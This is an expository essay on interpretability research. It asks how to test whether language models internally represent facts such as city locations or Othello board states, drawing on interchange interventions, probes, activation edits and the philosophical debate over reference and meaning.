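More than one algorithm may also match a network well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. To tell such procedures apart, researchers need swaps whose expected outputs differ between the procedures.

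### Activations the network never produces

An edited activation can lie outside the range that the network normally produces, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. Grant and colleagues show that this happens easily. Suppose a network's activations for some category fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the activation at (r, 0), measured from the centre, and the second from the one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps of single coordinates will produce activations outside the region that the originals fill, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

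They also found such shifts in three common methods, including distributed alignment search and the kind of edit that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap the labels linking people to countries. The shifts don't refute the results of these methods, because a shift is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore it. But a shift is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, since that pathway might produce the predicted answer or change behaviour that nobody tested.

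Interchange interventions copy only values that the network produced on real inputs, which is the usual defence of the method, but the edited activation as a whole did not come from a real input. For example, giving Oslo the latitude of Cairo while keeping its name and longitude describes a city that doesn't exist. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by choosing similar pairs. Rome has nearly the same longitude as Oslo, so giving Oslo the latitude of Rome produces a location within 200 kilometres of Rome. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty to the alignment search to keep edited activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shifts away from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy.

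*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It measures how far an edited activation a lies from the average μ of ordinary ones, allowing for how much they vary in each direction:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the ordinary activations. By default, the library flags activations with D above 2, a threshold that is too low for activations with many dimensions. If ordinary activations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, their typical distance is about √d, or 64 when d is 4,096. A better threshold would be based on the distances of ordinary activations not used to estimate μ and Σ.

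The library also labels an unusual activation harmful if it has a large effect on the output. But a successful swap should have a large effect, so this label can't distinguish a false success from a real one. To tell them apart, researchers have to repeat the swap with edits that stay within the normal range and see whether the effect remains.

### When a successful swap supports the claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of results. Patching should restore a behaviour, removal should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. For a claim that a network represents a property such as latitude, a successful swap is good evidence under these conditions:

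1. Before the test, the researchers stated which values the state stands for, what output each swap should produce and what kind of conversion they would allow.
2. The swaps include cases in which rival explanations predict different outputs. If the rival is country membership, for example, some swaps should be between cities in the same country.
3. Interchange accuracy is well above the score for leaving the activation alone, and the researchers report it for each item as well as on average.
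4. The result holds for cities, names and question types that played no part in finding the direction.
5. Random directions of the same size do much worse, and so does the same search on an untrained network.
6. Swapping between two inputs with the same value changes almost nothing, and swapping between different values leaves unrelated answers alone.
7. The effect doesn't depend on a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. If swapping one direction works but swapping the whole component doesn't, the researchers need another explanation for the difference, such as parts of the component that cancel each other out.
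8. The effect remains when the edited activations stay within the normal range.

Under these conditions, the swap is evidence that the network uses the state as a stand-in for latitude on the kinds of question tested. The separate test of relations between states is still needed to establish whether the network relies on a map.

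## Deciding whether the network represents the world or the text about it

Suppose researchers replace the part of Oslo's activation that carries latitude with the same part from Rome's, the model's answers change to fit Rome's latitude, and the swap passes all of these checks. The swapped part might stand for how far north a city is, or for something about the city's name, such as how often it appears near words like "snow" and "fjord". People write about snow in Oslo because Oslo is in the north, so the two descriptions agree on almost every city.

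Williams makes the same point about colours. A model may rely on a match between its states and how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy". Because people use similar words for similar colours, the states will also match the colours, but only as a side effect. Comparing a probe with static embeddings doesn't rule this out, because those embeddings contain only simple word counts, and the model could be relying on any pattern in text that a network can learn.

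### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In one thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands communicate through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers. Its replies seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal "coconut" to anything. Bender and Koller expect that if the speaker invented a catapult and described it, the octopus wouldn't understand what it was.

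The argument is strongest if a state can represent something only through a causal or informational link to it. Language models have such links, though they are indirect. For example, cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a long causal chain may be enough. They add that a barometer's reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

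Williams sees an obstacle to this reply. People often write about things that are absent, fictional or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. The obstacle seems smaller for the locations of cities, because Oslo doesn't move and most of what people write about its location is true.

### The structural reply

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that the arrangement of a model's states can supply the link that the octopus seems to lack. Suppose the octopus has arranged its signals for coconuts, palms and beaches much as those things are related on the island. If it came ashore, it could match each signal to its thing by finding the best fit between the two arrangements.

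Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from the word vectors of two languages without any example translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models learned only how expressions relate to one another. He also cites matches with image models, knowledge bases and recordings of brain activity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies similarly to the octopus thought experiment, citing evidence that simple linear maps can align the vectors of a text model with those of a vision model.

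Newman objected that anyone can find a match if they are free to choose the relation. Søgaard answers that researchers fix the relation in advance when they compare vectors by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them.

That is a good answer to Newman, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on its match with the world or with the text. If the way people use words mirrors how things look, a model that captured only word use would also align with a vision model. Søgaard adds that models perform better on other tasks when their structure is closer to that of other languages or knowledge bases. But better models probably match both the world and the text more closely, so this correlation doesn't show which match they rely on.

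Søgaard claims empirical support only for weak reference, which is reference to some representation of the world, such as image vectors, and not for strong reference, which is reference to the world itself. He also thinks that structure explains the reference of colour words more naturally than that of proper names, which depends on speakers passing a name on to one another. On this view, a chain of speakers would determine which city "Oslo" refers to, while structure might still explain what a model represents about the city's location.

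### Five conditions for representation

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein give |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Successful probes |
| These states affect what the system does | Edits to activations that change the output |
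| The system uses them in something like ordinary reasoning | Networks that track the hidden causes of their data |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | GPT-3's answers about directions and colours |
| A selective process produced them | Training, which favours weights that reduce error |

Patel and Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 captures how directions relate to one another. They gave it small grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After seeing examples only for north and east, GPT-3 could also answer for south and west. It also adapted to rotated grids, where the usual links between words and positions no longer held. This is good evidence that GPT-3 uses relations among directions. But the grids were text, and ordinary writing says a lot about how north relates to south, so the result doesn't show that those relations stand for anything outside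 text.

A 2024 study by Shai and colleagues is more directly relevant to the octopus example. They trained transformers on sequences produced by a process whose states the networks never saw. The networks' activations were arranged as one would expect if they encoded the probability of each hidden state. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a network can form something like a hypothesis about the process that produces its data.

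A small example shows why this still leaves two readings open. A correspondent is equally likely to be in Oslo or Cairo and sends one word a day. From Oslo the word is "snow" half the time and "sun" the other half, and from Cairo it is always "sun". After three days of "sun", the probability that the correspondent is in Oslo is

(1/2)³ / [(1/2)³ + 1] = 1/9

and the probability that the next word is "snow" is half of that, or 1/18. A network that predicts the next word perfectly might hold the number 1/9. That number is the probability that the correspondent is in Oslo, but it is also twice the probability of reading "snow" tomorrow. In the study by Shai and colleagues, the activations also carried information about words further ahead, so they held more than a prediction of the next word. They could still have stood for a richer pattern in the sequence.

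Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no strong judgement about the octopus. They think it clearly carries information about the catapult, but are unsure whether it meets the other conditions. Their case for language models also combines evidence from many networks. To show that Llama-2 represents latitude, researchers would need evidence of information, use and structure for the same state in that model.

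They also point out that the octopus argument doesn't cover models that process images as well as text. Many current models do process images, but their state at the word "Oslo" may still depend on text alone.

### Williams's argument from success

Williams's argument runs as follows:

1. A structural correspondence shows what a system represents only if it helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.
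2. A text-only model receives and produces nothing but text, so it is hard to see how coconuts or cities could matter to its success.
3. But people can describe the same behaviour as different tasks, such as naming a country's capital or predicting the likeliest next word. The same answer can succeed at one task and fail at the other.
4. The process that shaped the model's behaviour determines which description is right.
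5. Training on text shapes a model to produce likely words, while training on people's judgements can shape it to give true or appropriate answers.
6. A model could do either task by relying on a match with the world or on a match with text, so researchers need an experiment to find out which it uses.

Williams imagines a case in which the two tasks have different correct answers. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it, and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw", which is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

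Williams adopts Shea's idea that a system's history sets its standard of success, as it does for the frog that swallows a pellet, and looks for the equivalent history in the training of language models. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights according to the probability it gave the actual token. If the likeliest continuation is false, this procedure does not penalise the model for predicting it.

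Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, engineers train a second network to predict their preferences, and that network's scores guide further training. The people may be asked to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Williams concludes that truth now helps shape the model, so its task can include getting the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about feedback.

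### Whether training history settles the matter

One reply is that predicting text may require modelling the world. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next words a network can predict more easily if it models some physics internally. Training to predict text would then favour states that track the physical world.

Williams accepts that this could happen. If a prompt calls for text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to produce the mistakes such a person would make. It would be predicting text by using facts about the world. The reply doesn't refute Williams's claim about tasks, but it shows that knowing a model's task isn't enough to determine what its internal states represent, which is why he proposes an experiment.

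Søgaard objects more directly to views on which a language model can refer to things in the world only after training on feedback. A pre-trained model might already handle dialogue so well that this training would change none of its weights. The models before and after training would then be identical, yet on these views only the later one could refer. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people copied both models many times, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, although no one could find any difference between them.

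Williams's claim has a similar consequence. After Poland moves its capital, the answer "Warsaw" could be a failure for one copy and a success for its twin. Anyone who defines success by history has to accept cases like this.

Feedback also may not reward truth itself. If the people comparing answers haven't heard about the move to Kraków, they will prefer "Warsaw". Their judgements then train the model to say what they believe, which is usually but not always true. Truth probes have the same problem when every true statement in the training data is also commonly believed.

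### Moving the two relations apart

Williams proposes changing the geometry at one layer in two separate ways, one that brings it closer to the real relation between countries and capitals and one that brings it closer to the relation found in text. Whichever change improves the model's performance more shows which correspondence the model relies on. The test works only if the two relations differ, as they probably do for Australia and Nigeria.

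| Country | Capital | City probably mentioned most often with it |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos |

One way to make this precise is to use offsets between vectors. Let v(x) be the model's vector for a place x, and o the typical offset from a country to its city. For each country c, let cap(c) be its capital and top(c) the city mentioned most often with it. The mismatches with the real relation and the textual one are

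E_world = Σ ‖v(cap(c)) − v(c) − o‖²

E_text = Σ ‖v(top(c)) − v(c) − o‖²

If researchers keep o and the countries' vectors fixed, moving Canberra's vector changes only E_world, and moving Sydney's changes only E_text. Moving Paris's vector changes both, so France can't help separate the two relations. Researchers can reduce E_world and E_text separately by the same amount and compare how much the model improves. They should also try increasing each one, because a model that already does well has little room to improve.

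Williams would measure improvement by the probability of the right tokens for a model trained only to predict text, and by how often the answers are true for one trained on feedback. Researchers can avoid relying on his account of history by reporting both scores. If the same relation does best on both, they don't need to decide which score is correct.

The result could depend on the choice of prompts, however. After "The capital of Australia is", the real relation gives "Canberra", which is probably also the most likely next word. After "We flew to Australia and spent a week in", "Sydney" is more likely. A good predictor needs both the real relation and the one found in text, so researchers should report the result for each kind of prompt instead of a single overall result.

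Even if the real relation fits the results better than a simple textual one, the model might still rely on which city people *call* the capital. Texts usually name the right city, so researchers need cases where most texts are wrong or out of date to tell this explanation apart from the fact itself. Nigeria is a mild case, because it moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991 and older texts still call Lagos the capital. But a model trained only on text can't learn about a change that no text mentions, so researchers can use such cases to test what its states represent only if some of its training data gives the correct answer.

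### Adding a capital-city vector

The vector Williams discusses, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). The feed-forward network at layer 19 of GPT2-Medium adds it.

Merullo and colleagues tested this vector on prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. They replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector. The capital's average rank among possible next words rose from about 10th to 3rd, and the capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. In the 37% of cases where the vector had no real effect, the top prediction usually remained the country but was occasionally an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

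The result doesn't show whether this offset from country to capital works because it matches political geography or because it matches text. Static embeddings contain similar offsets. Merullo and colleagues found that the mechanism worked only for one-to-one relations, which is also a known limit of vector arithmetic in static embeddings.

The results for US states are more informative, because many state capitals are less famous than another city in the state. Sacramento, for example, is much less famous than Los Angeles. The same vector raised the average rank of state capitals from about 17th to 4th, and only 20% of cases showed no real effect. This counts against the idea that the vector simply leads to the state's most mentioned city. A stronger test would compare the ranks of Sacramento and Los Angeles before and after the edit.

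The method also has limits as a general account of how models recall capitals. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. When the prompt contained the answer, the models did not need many of their later feed-forward networks, so the mechanism seems to be for recalling information from training rather than reading it from the prompt.

### Moving cities on the internal map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to Williams's proposal by changing how well a model's states matched a real map. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave the model prompts of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and edited the layer 12 activation at the end of the city's name. In 80 small steps, they moved it either towards or away from an activation that the probe would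 read as the city's true location.

| Direction of the edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in how often the right country was in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Away from the true location | −49.6 | −69.8 |

Moving the activations away left both scores close to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that moving them closer helped little because the model was already performing near its best. They conclude that the model uses an internal map to predict the next word.

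The two edits may also differ in effect because they can differ enormously in size. If the probe is linear and the loss is squared error, each step multiplies the probe's error by a constant. Suppose the error is 4 degrees and each step changes it by 5%. After 80 steps towards the true location, the error is about 0.07 degrees, so the edit has changed the probe's reading by less than 4 degrees. After 80 steps away, the error is about 198 degrees, which puts the reading outside the range of possible latitudes. The second edit could ruin the answer just by producing an activation that the model never encounters. A random edit of the same size would be a fair control.

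A swap between two cities avoids this problem because it has a definite target. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then shifted Tokyo's activation towards the location of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but its answer didn't change to Argentina. The model's later layers therefore seem to respond to the edited directions, but a city's location along those directions isn't enough to determine its country.

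Williams raises two objections to the main experiment. First, he argues that because GPT-Neo had no training on human feedback, Chen and colleagues should have scored its answers by how likely they were as text, not by whether they were true. Second, and more importantly, they varied only how well the activations matched the real map. Moving an activation away from Tokyo's true location probably also moves it away from the pattern of words that people use about Tokyo.

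Researchers could add the missing comparison by drawing a second map from static embeddings. Probes on Barenholtz's entity vectors often put places far from their true positions, so the two maps would differ for many cities. They could then shift each city's activation towards its position on one map or the other, by the same amount in both cases. If the shift towards the real map helped more, the word counts behind the static embeddings couldn't explain the advantage, though a richer pattern in text still might.

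### Later work on spatial states

Two later studies intervene on positions described in a prompt, instead of the locations of real cities. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace of the activations that tracked where objects were. It then asked the model where an object was and added vectors from that subspace just before the model answered, using 100 samples for each spatial relation. The model's answers tended to follow the edit, though steering worked less well for "in front of" than for simpler phrases such as "left of". But a vector that only made the word "left" more likely would produce the same answer. The evidence would be stronger if moving one object also changed the model's answers about its distance from other objects.

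*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) uses a task in which a model follows movements through space step by step. When researchers replaced activations in the middle layers with those for a different position, the model's later answers shifted towards the path that would follow from that position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18. Deleting the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on this task and by 29% on questions about orientation, while deleting unrelated features had almost no effect.

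A model's ability to follow a path is harder to explain by which words usually occur together, because the position depends on the whole sequence of moves. The model seems to track the situation that the text describes. But in this task the text creates that situation, so there is no separate, real place that it could describe incorrectly.

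## All the tests applied to one network trained on Othello moves

Claims about what a network represents are usually hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the facts. Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is an exception. Each of the board's 64 squares is empty, black or white, and a short program can work out the state of every square from the moves. Researchers have therefore been able to run most of the tests on this one network.

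In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if B2 is empty, C2 is white and D2 is black, black can play on B2, which turns C2 black. A player with no legal move must pass. Discs can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to know whose disc is there now.

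### The network and its training

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its input was a list of moves, each a token naming one of the 60 squares that start the game empty. The network was not given the board or the rules, and nothing in its starting vectors indicated that C4 is next to C5.

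One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between championship players. The random-game version's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. This version's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

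### Naming the right fact

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong at the best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

| Probe | Random games | Championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| Non-linear | 1.7 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

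The non-linear probe did far better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so training had made the board much easier to read. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, compared with 75.0% for black and white. (Their untrained baseline of at most 37% isn't much use, because always guessing "empty" should do better than that.)

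A disc's colour depends on a product, as the label did in the example with two random bits. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m × t, where 1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can't compute this product from m and t.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours", so both sets of labels describe the same information. But the next layer can compute only "mine" and "yours" with a weighted sum. These labels also suit the task better, because a network that predicts moves for both players then needs one rule for legal moves instead of two. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong label, a danger that Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions".

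"Mine" could refer to the player about to move or to the player whose turn it would be if nobody had passed. Nanda and colleagues treated black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves, which matches the player about to move only until somebody passes. Garg found that the network's top choice was still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, even though the list of moves doesn't mark passes. A network that always alternated the players would usually choose an illegal move after a pass, so this one seems to keep track of whose turn it is.

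### A baseline in which no disc changes colour

Part of the probe's task is easy because, apart from the four central squares, which are never empty, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. Emptiness doesn't meet the "learned" condition for a world model, because an equally simple function could compute it from the input. Nearly half of all squares are empty, so including them also raises the probe's overall score.

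Garg trained predictors on who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but did not include which discs had since changed colour, to measure how much of the rest required keeping track of captures. This baseline serves the same purpose as static embeddings do for cities.

| What the predictor used | Black, white or empty (%) | Mine, yours or empty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed each disc, and when | 80 | 81 |
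| Activations, linear probe | 74 | 99 |
| Activations, non-linear probe | 89 | 98 |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than the baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for guessing captures would score higher. The non-linear scores are probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square.

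### Square by square

With 99.6% accuracy per square, the probe would get all 64 squares right in about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴) if its errors were independent. The true share could be higher, because one misjudged capture can affect several discs in a line and so concentrate the errors in fewer positions.

The errors also depend on the stage of the game and the history of each square. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. Li and colleagues, using non-linear probes of moderate size, found that squares were easiest to read when they had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. Averaging over all squares therefore partly hides mistakes on discs that have just changed colour, and those discs test whether the network follows captures.

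### Editing one square

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe could succeed even if the network represented no board. The activations might store only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello from its labels and compute the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the non-linear probes. These probes did poorly on the untrained network, but that doesn't rule it out, because training could have put the moves into a form that made the probe's calculation easier. The linear probe result makes the worry less serious, since a weighted sum can't compute the effect of a series of captures, but it doesn't show that the network uses the board.

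Li and colleagues tested this by changing one square at a time:

1. Run the network on part of a game that leads to a board B.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, which gives a different board B′.
3. Change the activation x at the latest move until the probe reads B′, by repeating x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x. Here L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is B′, and α sets the size of each step.
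4. Make the same kind of edit at every later layer.
5. If B′ allows N legal moves, take the network's N likeliest moves and compare them with the legal ones.

Suppose black is about to move and can play on B2 only because C2 is white and D2 is black. If the edit changes D2 to white, B2 stops being legal, and the network should no longer predict it.

Nanda and colleagues made a much simpler edit by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per board.

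| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, make a square empty | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, because it also takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means an average of 0.06 wrong moves, so at least 94% of the boards had none.

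These results answer Goldstein and Levinstein's worry. If only the probe had computed the board, there would be no reason to expect an edit that changed the probe's reading to produce the legal moves for the new board. The unreachable boards also rule out the explanation that the edit replaced the stored list of moves with the list from some other legal game. For example, the opening move always leaves four black discs and one white one. Changing a black disc to white leaves three black and two white, which no legal game produces after one move. Later layers still seem to apply the rules correctly to such boards. The simple edit adds to this evidence, because a fixed direction is much less able than a flexible procedure to supply the answer itself.

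Editing a single layer often wasn't enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably from earlier activations that still held the original board. So information about the board exists in more than one place, and a failed edit at one layer wouldn't have shown that the network didn't use it.

The edits show that the network can act on a wrong board that researchers have inserted, but not that its own mistakes come from a wrong board, which Harding's test for misrepresentation requires. The championship version makes enough illegal moves for such a test. Researchers could look for an illegal move that would be legal on the board the probe reads, edit the network to correct the wrong square, and check whether it stops predicting that move.

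### Local rules and late moves

If the network first computed the board and then worked out the legal moves from it, the whole board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the whole board, and more often so towards the end of the game. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

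Simpler clues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But the network still uses the board then. Edits to positions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to improve it.

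Researchers trying to trace the calculation have found many small rules. In one analysis described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), researchers found an early-layer neuron that responds to a capturing move and changes the colour of the trapped discs in the network's internal board. In another, researchers described each neuron by the combinations of squares that activate it. For example, a neuron might respond to "B2 is empty, C2 is yours and D2 is mine", which makes B2 a legal move. Neurons for such conditions were mostly in layers 5 and 6.

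The researchers who found the early neuron think that the network reconstructs the board with many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, though they couldn't rule out that it also has one compact method. These findings count against the idea that the network has learned a single general rule for captures, but not against the idea that it represents the board. A collection of local rules can produce the right state for every square, which later layers can then use. But a local rule may be missing or wrong for unusual positions, so good results on common positions are weaker evidence about rare ones than they would be if the network used a general rule.

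The network also gives some probability to illegal moves that are not its top choice. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability of these moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. They also trained linear probes that could separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: moves onto an occupied square, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. They didn't edit the directions these probes found, so it isn't clear whether the network uses those directions.

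### Two versions with very different results

Vafa and colleagues applied their measures of state equivalence to both of Li and colleagues' networks. They also repeated their test with detours, replacing some of each network's moves with random legal ones.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 1% replaced | Legal games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
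| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | | |

The version trained on random games almost always accepted the same continuations after two games that led to the same board, but the one trained on championship games almost never did. As with the shortest taxi routes, the probability threshold may account for some of this failure, since experts avoid legal but bad moves. The threshold wouldn't explain why most of the championship version's games became illegal after a few unexpected moves.

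The random-game version was trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the expert-game version, so the difference between them could come from the amount of data, the kind of data, or both. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random play teaches the rules and expert play teaches habits.

The probe results for the two networks differ more than they appear to, although Vafa and colleagues say that earlier tests rated the networks similarly. Non-linear probes got 90.6% of squares right in the championship version and 98.3% in the other. If errors on different squares were independent, the whole board would be correct in about 0.2% of positions for the championship version and 33% for the other. A claim about the whole board should therefore have looked doubtful for the championship version from the start.

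### Agreement among seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves. They found that the models had learned very similar features, which they could match between models without labelled examples. They conclude that the models had learned the layout of the board, and consider their evidence considerably stronger than that of earlier work.

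The study shows that the original result isn't limited to one type of network. It is weaker evidence that the models represent the board, because they all learned from the same kind of move lists. They could share features that describe which moves tend to follow each other, and those features would also match across models. Editing a square in each model and checking which moves it then predicts as legal would be a more direct test.

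### Whether the network has a map of the board

The network stores the state of each square, but it might not use a map of how the squares are arranged. Li and colleagues plotted the probe's weights for all 64 squares and found a rough grid, with neighbouring squares near each other. Probes on the untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so part of the pattern doesn't depend on training. Li and colleagues left the meaning of the pattern for future study.

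*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for signs that the network combines a vector for each square with a vector for its state, as in Zhang and McCoy's formula for lists of numbers. A separate probe for every square ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Shared structure would make the code more systematic, but it wouldn't show that later layers use the distances between squares, because those layers could find legal moves with separate weights for every line on the board. To test for a map, researchers would have to disturb the arrangement of the squares' vectors while keeping each vector tied to its own square.

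The table gives the results for the version trained on random games, except where it names the other one.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the squares with a linear probe | 99.6% correct for "mine", "yours" and "empty" | Passes |
| Compare with an untrained network | Non-linear probes wrong on 1.7% of squares, against 25.4% | Passes |
| Compare with a baseline that ignores captures | 99% against 81% for "mine" and "yours", 74% against 80% for black and white | Passes only with the right labels |
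| Check the whole board | Accuracy falls late in the game | Partly passes |
| Compare games that reach the same board | Precision of 0.98, but 0.00 for the championship version | Depends on the version |
| Change one square | Errors fall from about 2.7 to 0.1 | Passes |
| Change it to give an unreachable board | Errors fall from 2.59 to 0.06 | Passes |
| Correct one of the network's own mistakes | No result in these studies | Open |
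| Check that the board comes before the moves | Fails increasingly often after move 30 | Fails as a complete account |
| Disturb the arrangement of the squares | Only plots of the arrangement | Open |

The table has no row for removing information because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues replaced values instead, which is the better choice here because every square always has a state. It also has no row for whether the network represents the world or the text about it, because the moves in Othello determine the board completely. A record of the moves therefore can't disagree with the board, whereas a text can still name a country's old capital after the capital has moved.

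### What carries over to other networks

Networks trained on chess are the closest comparison to the Othello network. According to Li and colleagues, Toshniwal and others trained a language model on chess games in 2021, and the moves it predicted suggested that it tracked the board. Cao and colleagues cite later work, including a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen, that used linear probes to recover the board position from such networks.

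Two chess games can reach the same arrangement of pieces but differ in whether a king may still castle, because the king has already moved in one of them. Such pairs would be a good test of whether a network tracks the full state of the game or only the visible pieces. If a chess network learned from human games, researchers should also test it on random legal moves, because the championship version of Othello-GPT looked competent until its games became unlike those in its training data.

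The methods carry over to general language models more easily than the conclusion does. Nobody can list every fact that a language model might represent, so researchers may never try the label that matches the model's own encoding. Researchers missed the matching label even in Othello, where each square has only three states. There is also usually no complete list of correct outputs after an edit. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal after researchers change a disc, but if they edit a language model's representation of Oslo's latitude, they have to decide which answers should change.

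Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that the rules of Othello work much like a grammar, because they determine which moves may follow which. A network could learn these rules without being able to model physical causes, so success at Othello is weak evidence that language models can model such causes.

Vafa and colleagues tested language models on seating puzzles, which have a complete list of facts. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one arrangement. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements the same way for only 21% of the pairs.

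The 21% figure makes GPT-4 look more erratic than it was. Vafa and colleagues tested each pair with five further statements and failed it if GPT-4's judgements differed on any of them. If matches were independent, a model whose judgements matched on 73% of single statements would pass about 21% of the pairs. GPT-4 was still inconsistent about a situation with only six possible arrangements, and its perfect score on the completed puzzles did not reveal this.
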